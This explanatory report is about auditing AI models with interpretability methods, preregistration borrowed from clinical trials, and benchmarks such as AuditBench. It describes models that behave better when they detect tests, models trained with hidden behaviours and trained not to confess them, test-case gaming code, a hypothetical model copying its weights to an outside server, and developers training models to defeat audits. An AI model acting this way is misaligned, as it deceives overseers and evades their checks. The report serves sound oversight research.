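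Causal abstraction, a more ambitious kind of explanation, has a related problem. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and looks for activations that represent one of its variables. If swapping those activations changes the network's output just as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The result depends on how the researcher maps activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also achieved 100% agreement on the name-completion task using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the agreement must have come from the map.

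The proof establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach and treats the dispute as being about which operations may count as evidence. Allowing only linear maps is one sensible rule, and according to that paper nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation in this causal role. But the parasite features passed the test with linear maps, so the rule is not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even genuine agreement doesn't establish where in the network a variable is represented.

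An auditor who searches for *v* with a trained map should therefore record what kinds of map the search allowed and repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds on that copy too, its success on the real model is weak evidence.

### Two explanations and a third

The two conflicting studies that Lan and colleagues describe concerned small networks trained to combine reorderings. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in succession. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks convert each reordering into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued, with support from interventions, that the neurons instead respond to families of reorderings, such as all those that move a given object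 to a given position.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had noticed real properties of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small set of points the network has learned, and this structure explains both sets of observations.

They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the 2024 explanation could not be true. The results went in the same direction. The interventions had been run correctly, but their results would have seemed to support the explanation whether or not it was right.

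For stronger evidence, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. If the explanation is right, the program can use it as a shortcut instead of trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time. The 2024 explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. They caution that a failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because they may have translated it poorly into a program. These networks have only one hidden layer, and the same approach would be much harder for a large language model.

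### Results can depend on the prompts

An intervention that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. Lan and colleagues list prompt format, data choice and random seed among the factors that can substantially change which components appear to matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

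The prompts also determine how much the outcome can change. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between harmful requests and harmless versions of them. Refusal shifted consistently in OLMo, but in Llama it jumped in both directions with no clear pattern. The patch was working in Llama, since it consistently affected the model's moral judgements. But Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left refusal almost no room to rise.

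The invented audit has the reverse limitation. Misconduct is at 2%, so it has far more room to rise than to fall. If the auditor added *v* to see whether conduct improved, the number of misconduct cases could fall by at most 10.

The scenarios may also be too similar. Suppose 30 of the 45 cases came from 60 scenarios that were all variations on one story about a log file. The result would largely be about that story, and the original calculation would overstate the evidence because it treated the scenarios as independent. Rewriting the scenarios in several formats and reporting the count for each would reveal this.

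### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose a general way to avoid overclaiming. They use the three levels of causal question set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and evidence for one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Applied to the auditor's experiment, the levels look like this:

| Level | Question | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|
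| Association | Do *v* and tests go together? | Activations at layer 20 distinguish tests from ordinary requests |
| Intervention | Does changing *v* change conduct? | Subtracting α*v* raised misconduct across these 500 scenarios |
| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would conduct have been different? | Very little without further assumptions about what stays fixed |

The overall rise from 10 cases to 45 does not establish the counterfactual claim that the model behaved well in scenario 212 because it recognised a test. It also does not show that *v* is the only route to good conduct, since suppressing another direction might have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a control handle. It lets someone change the behaviour, but the model may not use it as a single concept, and it may combine several.

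A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". The study attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and does not conclude that the findings are unreliable. But a regulator who reads "the model encodes test awareness at layer 20" will probably take it literally, so audit reports need plainer verbs.

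### What the specification leaves out

Even with all eleven fields filled in, the auditor's specification omits four things that a reader would need in order to interpret the result.

| Omission | How it could change the meaning of the 45 cases | What the auditor could attach |
|---|---|---|
| How the auditor derived *v* | *v* may reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as length or subject | Both sets of prompts, the code, and the other vectors the auditor tried |
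| Side effects | The model may have become confused and stopped following instructions | Scores on ordinary tasks with and without the subtraction |
| Safeguards and tools | Filters may block the misconduct in the real product, or extra tools may make it worse | A comparison of the test set-up with the product |
| The developer's training | The model may have practised on similar scenarios | A signed statement from the developer, and results on new scenarios |

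The hash of *v* identifies its exact numbers but not where they came from. Their origin matters partly because an auditor who tried 200 vectors and reported the best one would have much weaker evidence than an auditor who tried only one. Preregistration addresses this problem.

Side effects are easy to miss because the auditor is looking only for misconduct. A model that can no longer follow a long instruction may leave out a required log entry, and the grader may count that as concealment. If scores on ordinary tasks fell sharply under the subtraction, lost ability would probably explain some of the 45 cases.

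The training history is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. Lan and colleagues recommend checking that nothing from an evaluation has leaked into training, tuning or prompt design, and confirming results on stricter held-out data where leakage is possible. Published scenarios can end up in training data by accident. A developer that knew the auditor's method could also deliberately train the model to behave well in tests even with *v* suppressed. The model might then detect tests through some other direction, and the recorded intervention would not reveal the problem. Using new scenarios and computing a new vector from the final model would make it harder to defeat the audit this way.

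### Why absence is hardest to establish

Suppose the developer's next model shows 10 cases both with and without the subtraction. The subtraction might be too weak, *v* might be the wrong direction, or later layers might have compensated. One successful intervention is enough to show that a model's conduct can get worse. Showing that nothing inside the model would make it worse would require ruling out every direction, layer and scenario, including those nobody tried.

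The choice of layer alone can produce a false negative. When Reblitz-Richardson patched harmless content into Llama's processing of harmful requests, the effect on refusal was −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but only −0.014 at layer 16, apparently because whether the model would refuse was already determined by that layer. A specification giving the layer as 16 would have been accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded from the result that the content did not affect refusal.

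An intervention tested on a small sample can also miss a real effect. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning so that it excused a harmful request. The model still refused all seven requests, which seemed to suggest that its decision could not be reversed. But zero out of seven is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as about 43%, and in a later series the strongest openings turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance.

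Five hundred scenarios are much better than seven, but they can still miss a real effect. If suppression doubled misconduct from 2% to 4%, comparing 500 runs with suppression to 500 without it would detect the difference less than half the time. It would usually detect a rise to 6%. The developer should report the smallest rise that the experiment could reliably have found, together with the result of a positive control. Instead of "we found no effect", the developer would then write "this vector, at this strength and layer, probably does not raise misconduct by more than about 4 points in these scenarios".

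### Converging methods and narrower claims

Some researchers would reply that every experimental science has these problems and copes with them. Méloux and colleagues discuss an approach from neuroscience in which researchers trust an explanation more after it passes several different kinds of test. Besides finding a second vector by another method, the auditor could add or remove cues in the prompts that the model is being tested. If adding "this is a simulation" lowered misconduct, and suppressing either vector raised it much more than the random controls did, a parasite feature or a general disturbance would be a much less likely explanation.

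The methods must be able to fail independently, though. Two vectors computed from the same badly matched prompts would agree and share the same flaw. Changing the prompts avoids the problems of vectors but has its own, because a model told it is in a simulation may reasonably conclude that falsifying a log harms nobody.

The auditor could also make a narrower claim, such as that subtracting α*v* at layer 20 raised misconduct by 7 points in these 500 scenarios, 2 points more than subtracting random vectors of the same length. That claim doesn't require the result to have a unique explanation or *v* to be the model's own concept of a test. Most of the objections above wouldn't apply to it, though doubts about the grader still would. But a regulator would learn much less from it than from "the model behaves well because it knows it is being watched", and would still have to decide whether a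 2-point difference that may be due to chance justifies asking the developer for more work.

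## What would clinical trial protocols add?

A larger experiment could show whether the 2-point difference is real, but readers would also want to know how many other experiments the auditor had tried first. Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. Before a trial starts, they now write a protocol that sets out its question, methods and analysis, and they enter the main points in a public registry. Researchers in other fields call this preregistration.

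### 320 tests and 16 false positives

Suppose the model has 32 layers and the auditor subtracts *v* at each of them at 10 different strengths, which makes 320 tests. At the usual 5% level, a test of an intervention that does nothing will still report an effect 5% of the time. If *v* has no effect at any layer or strength, the average number of false positives is

320 × 0.05 = 16

The auditor could publish the specification of the most striking of these. All eleven fields could be correct, and a second auditor who used the same scenarios and seed could get the same count, but the file would not show that there were 319 other runs.

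These tests are correlated, because subtracting *v* at layer 20 probably has much the same effect as subtracting it at layer 21. The correlation changes the chance of getting at least one false positive, but not the average of 16, since averages add up whether or not the tests are related.

| How the 320 tests are related | Average number of false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
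| All independent | 16 | Over 99.9999% |
| The 10 strengths at a layer always agree, and layers are independent | 16 | 81% |
| All 320 always agree | 16 | 5% |

In the last row the auditor usually gets no false positives, but one time in 20 gets 320 of them.

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 320 tests would have to meet a threshold of about 1 in 6,400. The auditor's rise from 10 cases to 45 would still meet it easily. Multiple testing is a much bigger problem for the comparison with random vectors. Suppose subtracting any vector of this size, at any layer, leads to misconduct in 7% of scenarios. A typical run of 500 scenarios would then have about 35 cases, but the highest count in 320 independent runs would usually be above 50. If 45 cases were the highest count in 320 runs, it would be no evidence that *v* differs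 from a random vector. Readers can allow for this only if the auditor reports the number of runs.

### What a protocol fixes in advance

SPIRIT, the main checklist for trial protocols, dates from 2013. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) updated it in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* after surveying 317 people and holding a meeting of 30 experts. They begin with the statistician Douglas Altman's view that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". The new checklist has 34 items, and the ones below bear most directly on the auditor's experiment.

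| Item | What the protocol should contain | What the auditor could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The specific question | Change the hypothesis to fit the result |
| Population | Who is eligible | Drop scenarios that went the wrong way |
| Intervention and comparator | Enough detail to replicate both | Report the best of many layers and strengths |
| Primary outcome | The exact measure and when to take it | Report a different kind of misconduct |
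| Sample size | The number and the assumptions behind it | Add scenarios until a difference appears |
| Analysis | The statistical method and the handling of missing data | Try several tests and report the most favourable |
| Stopping | Any early looks at the data, and who decides to stop | Stop while the result looks good |
| Amendments | How the researchers will announce changes | Change the plan quietly |

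For the outcome item, the protocol has to name the measurement (such as systolic pressure), the form in which the researchers will analyse it (such as the change since the start), how they will combine patients' results (such as the median), and the time point. "Blood pressure" alone would not be enough, and "misconduct" in the invented audit is about as vague. The auditor would have to decide in advance whether an omitted log entry counts, and whether to grade the model's first answer or the whole conversation.

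SPIRIT also covers blinding and the sponsor's role, which the eleven fields of an intervention specification leave out. Blinding means keeping people such as the graders unaware of which treatment each participant received. The entry on the sponsor's role includes any authority the sponsor has over the trial's conduct, analysis and reporting. In an AI audit, that entry would have to mention a developer's right to redact findings.

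### ICH M11 and its machine-readable fields

ICH M11 serves a similar purpose to SPIRIT, which is a checklist for people, but its format lets software process part of it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, produced the guideline. ICH's regulatory members adopted M11 on 19 November 2025, and it took effect in the EU on 11 June 2026. In the United States, FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), issued in May, adopts the guideline as a non-binding recommendation but still calls the accompanying template a draft.

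EMA's *ICH M11 Clinical electronic structured harmonised protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025) is a template that gives every clinical trial protocol the same main headings. If a main heading doesn't apply to a trial, authors must keep it and write "Not applicable", so a reader can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The same rule could help readers of published AI test results, where most evaluators leave the temperature blank.

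For each primary objective, the template has a table with rows for the population, the treatment, the endpoint (the measured outcome) and the summary that compares the groups. Further rows cover intercurrent events, which are events during treatment that complicate the result, such as a patient starting another drug. Researchers decide in advance how to handle each one. Other headings cover early looks at the data, corrections for multiple tests, and sample size.

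EMA's 302-page technical specification then describes every field in the template for software. The field for the main reason behind an amendment, for example, has these properties:

- a data type, in this case a choice from a fixed list
- a code, C218696, which points to a public definition of the field
- a conformance rule, under which authors fill in the field only if the protocol is not the original version
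- a cardinality, which sets how many values belong to each amendment
- the 15 permitted values, each with its own code

One permitted value is "Change In Strategy" (C218496), which authors must choose when they alter a primary endpoint. A regulator could therefore search thousands of protocols for trials that changed their primary endpoint partway through, without reading any of them.

The endpoint, however, is ordinary text. Software can find it and detect changes, but a person has to judge whether they matter. Systems for exchanging these protocols are also at an early stage. HL7's *Clinical Study Protocol* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for health data, transmits protocols mostly as narrative text, with only some elements structured. M11 standardises where the content goes. FDA points out that it doesn't explain how to design a good trial, so a badly designed trial can still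 have a correctly formatted protocol.

An intervention specification describes the treatment precisely enough for software to carry it out, but has nowhere to state a hypothesis or primary outcome. M11 covers both but describes the treatment in prose. An AI protocol could use M11's headings and put the hash of the intervention specification in the treatment row.

### Does registration work?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, whereas all of the later ones had.

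Kaplan and Irvin considered whether the later trials had faced tougher comparisons, but the share that used a placebo was almost the same (60% before and 64% after). They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been able to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%.

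That is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation. General care for heart patients improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list received their first funding before 2000, when the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened, so many of them had probably started before they could register. Registration may have restricted what those investigators could report, but it can't have shaped how they designed their trials.

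Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared them for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It checked for outcome switching, in which researchers drop, add or swap outcomes without saying so. Declared changes counted as correct, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies. The reports handled 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones correctly, and they included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

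Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Some editors objected that registry entries are less reliable than full protocols, although only 29 of the trials had made a pre-trial protocol public. Another journal suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if the main results are unaffected. That objection is partly fair, because the letters did not address whether a switch mattered clinically, so 58 is not a count of wrong conclusions. But an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

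Later work has found the problem in many other samples. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the articles didn't report whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the rate of undisclosed switching must be lower, by an unknown amount. Some discrepancies are fairly mild. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials, most commonly a different time of measurement.

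Outside medicine, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, checked 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. Among studies with a hypothesis, results fully supported it in 45% of those that were preregistered and 57% of those that were not. Bennett and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter in practice. One likely reason the difference is small is that 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none.

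On this evidence, registration makes switching detectable but doesn't prevent it. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. In an AI audit, software can compare the layer, the strength and the hash of *v* with the registered values in seconds, but a person would still have to check the outcome.

Judging by the collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, AI evaluators have barely begun to preregister, so it is not yet known whether preregistration changes what they report.

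### The invented audit as a protocol

Suppose the auditor treats the 320 runs on the original 500 scenarios as exploration, settles on layer 20 and α = 6, and then deposits this protocol with an outside body:

| Part | The auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Subtracting α*v* raises misconduct more than subtracting a random vector of the same length |
| Population | 3,000 new scenarios, which an outside group writes and the auditor has not seen, run on model 7c1e…04 |
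| Intervention | The specification with hash 3fa0…9c, which subtracts α*v* at layer 20 on every token |
| Comparator | The same operation with each of 20 random vectors; also the unmodified model |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of scenarios in which a blinded grader, using the attached rules, finds misconduct in the model's answer |
| Answers that reach the length limit | Count as misconduct only if the misconduct comes before the cut-off |
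| Sample size | All 3,000 scenarios for each vector and for the unmodified model |
| Analysis | The result supports the hypothesis if the misconduct rate with *v* is higher than with every one of the 20 random vectors |
| Stopping rule | Nobody compares the groups until every run is complete. The auditor stops early only if more than 5% of the first 300 answers with *v* suppressed are unreadable, and reports that this happened |
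| Amendments | The auditor logs each change, with its date and reason, before applying it |

Requiring *v* to beat all 20 random vectors keeps the false-positive rate at 1 in 21, just below 5%.

The sample size depends on the effect the auditor expects. If the true rate is 7% for every random vector and 9% for *v*, then *v* should have the highest measured rate in more than 90% of experiments with 3,000 scenarios, but in only about half of those with 500. The original experiment was therefore too small for the comparison that mattered most. Even 3,000 may be too few if some random vectors are much more disruptive than others, so the auditor should use the exploratory runs to estimate how much they vary.

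The stopping rule prevents the subtler error of ending the experiment as soon as the result looks significant. An auditor who ran an ordinary significance test five times during the experiment, and stopped once the result passed the 5% level, would have about a 14% chance of a false positive. Unreadable answers are a safer reason to stop because they don't depend on whether the results support the hypothesis.

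The auditor's job is easier than a trialist's in one respect, because the auditor can run every scenario under every condition. A patient in most trials receives only one of the treatments, so researchers have to assign patients at random and hope the groups are similar. But 3,000 scenarios are not like 3,000 patients, because they all test a single model, and the result might not hold for the developer's next one.

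The amendment log could borrow M11's fields, including how far the study had progressed at each change. Two invented entries show why that is useful.

| Field | Amendment 1 | Amendment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | No answers graded | 40% of answers graded |
| Change | Raise the length limit from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens | Stop counting omitted log entries as misconduct |
| Reason | Protocol Design Error | Change In Strategy |
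| Likely to affect the reliability of the results? | Yes, fewer answers will be cut short | Yes, this alters the primary outcome |

A reader has little reason to worry about Amendment 1, because the auditor made it before anyone had results. Amendment 2 might also be sensible, perhaps because graders found that the scenarios didn't make clear which log entries were required. But by then someone could have noticed which way the results were heading, so the auditor should report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one.

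### Private rehearsals

The trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, so nobody could run such a trial 320 times in secret and register the version that worked. An auditor could do that with an intervention, because running the 500 scenarios 320 times would cost less than $400 at the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues gave for a small model, 12 cents per 100,000 tokens.

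A dated deposit doesn't solve this, because the auditor may have seen the results before making it. Late registration happens in medicine too, but it is easier to spot there because recruiting patients leaves a long trail of records. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 92 of 559 trials were registered only after they were complete.

New scenarios are a better safeguard. If an outside group withholds the 3,000 scenarios until the auditor has deposited the protocol, the auditor can rehearse on other material without harm. A setting that won by luck among the original 500 scenarios has no advantage on new ones, so the final test keeps its stated false-positive rate no matter how many runs came before it. An outsider should also choose the seed that generates the random vectors, or the auditor could search for a seed that produces 20 unusually weak ones. The new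 scenarios must also differ in substance from the old ones, because a lucky result may carry over to rewordings.

When an auditor works through a developer's servers, the developer's logs would show how many runs took place, but they don't help if the developer does the experiment itself.

### Exploration often finds the problem

In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues organised, the teams did not know what hidden objective they were looking for, so they could not have named a primary outcome for it. An auditor who could report only registered hypotheses would miss whatever nobody had thought of in advance.

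Trial protocols don't impose this restriction. M11 has a separate heading for exploratory objectives, and researchers may depart from a plan if they say so. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes that such departures can often improve a study. Bennett and colleagues, for example, had registered a plan to double-check 10% of their own review's papers, but they found too much disagreement and checked all of them instead. They disclosed the change, and it made their results more reliable.

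Exploratory findings can also be serious enough to act on. Suppose that on the 200th attempt, with *v* suppressed, the model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server. The auditor should report this at once, with the number of attempts. A single clear transcript shows that the modified model can behave this way, and correcting for 320 tests doesn't change that. The auditor then needs a protocol to establish how often it happens and whether suppressing *v* in particular is the cause.

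### When the sponsor controls the subject

Unlike a drug company, which makes the drug but doesn't control the patients' bodies, an AI developer makes the subject of the experiment. If the protocol were public, the developer would know exactly which test to train the next version to pass.

Medical protocols already omit some details for a similar reason. Under SPIRIT, any feature that would make the random assignment predictable goes into a separate document that the staff enrolling patients can't see. M11 lets authors leave out details of early analyses if publishing them could compromise the trial. An auditor could deposit the full protocol with an outside body, publish only its hash, and release the text after the audit. The developer would still see the intervention when it ran on the company's servers, so the auditor should record the model's hash before sending anything.

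When a developer runs experiments on its own model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, it is the sponsor, the investigator and the maker of the subject. It could still register a protocol before it finishes training the model, when it cannot yet rehearse on the final version. The protocol would have to specify how to compute *v* instead of giving its hash, because the final vector would not exist yet. The company could do some rehearsal on earlier versions, but it would have committed to a test before it knew whether the finished model would pass.

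## How well do auditors use evidence about model internals?

Preregistration limits which results an auditor can present as the main finding, but someone still has to decide what those results support. Researchers have begun to measure how well readers do this, mostly using AI models as the readers. They usually compare the conclusions readers reach with and without evidence about the audited model's internals.

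### Sixty policy passages and ten kinds of evidence

For *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Seunghyun Yoo had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 audit reports about 60 passages from AI laws and policies. In each report, the model had to identify the issues in a passage, quote the words that supported each finding, and cite any other evidence it used. It audited each passage under ten conditions that differed only in the extra evidence it received.

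In one condition, the auditor got surface evidence, which was up to five sentences from the passage containing words such as "risk" or "compliance". In another, it got internal evidence from a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the same passage. Four tools supplied this evidence:

- a sparse autoencoder, with readable labels for the concepts that seemed active
- the logit lens, which shows the words a model is leaning towards at an intermediate layer
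- steering, with a record of how the model's next-word predictions changed
- short written guesses about what the activations meant

In a hybrid condition, the auditor received both surface and internal evidence. In a control condition, the auditor unknowingly received internal evidence from a different passage. In the remaining conditions, the auditor received the passage alone or the output of a single tool.

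Five human reviewers wrote their own summaries of the passages before seeing any reports, then scored reports from four conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. The grounding score measures how closely a report ties its claims to the passage. The misuse score measures how far a report overinterprets internal evidence or relies on irrelevant items, so lower is better.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
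|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When auditors had internal evidence instead of surface evidence, the average number of citations per report rose from 3.87 to 10.13. Correctness barely changed, but grounding was worse in 53 of the 60 cases and better in none.

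The auditor cited 93% of the sparse autoencoder's labels but only 3% of the steering records, even though the steering records are the closest thing in this experiment to an intervention specification with its result. A label such as "transparency" is easier to work into a sentence about policy than a steering record, which is a list of changed predictions.

### Evidence from the wrong case

When the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, the auditor still made 9.65 citations per report. In one case, the passage covered confidentiality and complaints under Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The auditor correctly identified the confidentiality duty but cited internal evidence about transparency that belonged to another passage.

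Of the 60 wrong-case reports, 39 had both high correctness and high misuse. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right could easily have approved these reports.

The figure of 39 is the number of wrong-case reports that scored 4 for correctness. It adds little about misuse, because the reviewers gave all 60 wrong-case reports the maximum misuse score. Every surface report scored 1 for misuse, since it had no internal evidence to misuse. The more informative result is that the auditor cited irrelevant evidence almost as often as relevant evidence. The irrelevant evidence also seems to have reduced correctness, which was lower than with surface evidence in 54 of 60 cases.

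### Why the hybrid result is hard to interpret

The hybrid reports were the most useful on average. Compared with surface evidence alone, usefulness improved in 17 cases, stayed the same in 40 and fell in 3. The surface sentences may have kept the auditor's attention on the passage, so that it treated the internal evidence as secondary. But the hybrid package contained about 23 items on average and the surface package about 3, so the improvement could also have come from more, and more varied, material. Yoo therefore treats the hybrid package as a design idea to test further, for instance by limiting its size.

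Comparing the hybrid package with internal evidence alone avoids most of that problem. Adding about 3 surface items to about 20 internal ones raised grounding from 3.25 to 4.50, and the small increase in quantity is unlikely to explain so large a change. But the surface items were sentences from the passage, so an auditor that only repeated them would have scored well for grounding.

The usefulness gain is also small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. Two reviewers scored the same reports for 20 of the cases, and their usefulness scores matched only 53% of the time but were within one point 93% of the time.

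### A separate patching experiment

Yoo also used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to questions about rules. There were 60 short questions with two possible answers. Half concerned the force of a rule, such as whether it imposes an obligation, and half concerned who has authority. Each question had a clean prompt and an altered one. The experiment patched values from the clean prompt into the altered one, at one layer and token at a time, and measured

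recovery = (*m* patched − *m* altered) / (*m* clean − *m* altered)

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference.

For questions about a rule's force, patching the last token of the prompt gave a recovery of about 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8. Both exceeded the threshold of 0.09 set by patching random locations. No location exceeded the threshold for questions about authority. When the two answers swapped places, layers 7 and 8 still passed, as did layer 10, but no location passed with a different prompt template. The main result comes from only six pairs of prompts per question type, and the 95% interval for layer 7 runs from 0.03 to 0.40.

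This supports the narrow claim that, under one template, these layers affect how Gemma settles on an answer. It does not show that Gemma used broad concepts like accountability, which the auditor kept citing from the autoencoder's labels. The auditor never saw the patching results, so the experiment does not test whether it would have described them accurately.

Yoo's study used only small models and an AI auditor, and did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistakes. Internal evidence also had little chance of helping, because the reports were about what a policy passage required and the auditor could read the passage. Gemma's activations could at best show how another model had processed it. The invented audit differs because its claim is about the model itself.

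### AuditBench and its 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

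Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed to their behaviours on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using either examples of replies that concealed the behaviour or a method that also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

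An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each of these tools used a second AI model to write a large batch of varied prompts and collect the replies, and none of them used activations.

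Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects, which depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Hidden behaviour learned from | Training to conceal it | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet examples | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Discreet examples | Roughly unchanged |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
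| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well alone barely helped the agent. For example, one model secretly wrote code that gave the expected answers to test cases without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming-contest problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. With a model that opposed AI regulation, however, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

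The worst tool was an intervention that added a vector meant to make the model more honest. With this tool, the agent's success fell to 22.3%. The steered models' outputs often included false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The software had applied the vector as intended, but the agent misread the result.

These percentages may not apply to models that nobody has deliberately given a secret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways, matching models with the same quirk on how often they displayed it. Interpretability tools found the quirks far more easily in some models than in others. The tools often did worst when the model learned the quirk through a more realistic version of its normal training. If real misconduct arises in a similar way, benchmarks like AuditBench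 could make white-box tools look better than they are.

### Stronger AI readers

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and a more capable model might get more out of the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus read transcripts of a model's behaviour and estimated how likely a proposed change to the prompt was to change that behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

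Opus did no better when it could also use any of three tools for reading activations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results, as did an overnight attempt to optimise each tool's instructions and settings. Some tool outputs improved the models' predictions, but others misled them or left out important information. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

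Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, because changing the model's activations would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Their result therefore covers only observational evidence and doesn't show how well Opus would interpret the invented auditor's counts of 10 and 45. It may even be a reason to prefer interventions, since the tools lacked information about causes.

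One study did find a benefit from internal evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. They gave the descriptions to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which investigated a model from the 2025 hidden-objectives game. With the descriptions but no access to the training data, the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

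That is a real improvement, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from model internals, which was reasonable but may have widened the gap. The descriptions sometimes include made-up details. One quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such phrase.

The two studies may disagree because their targets differ. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a secret learned through special training often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so a description that mentions it adds little.

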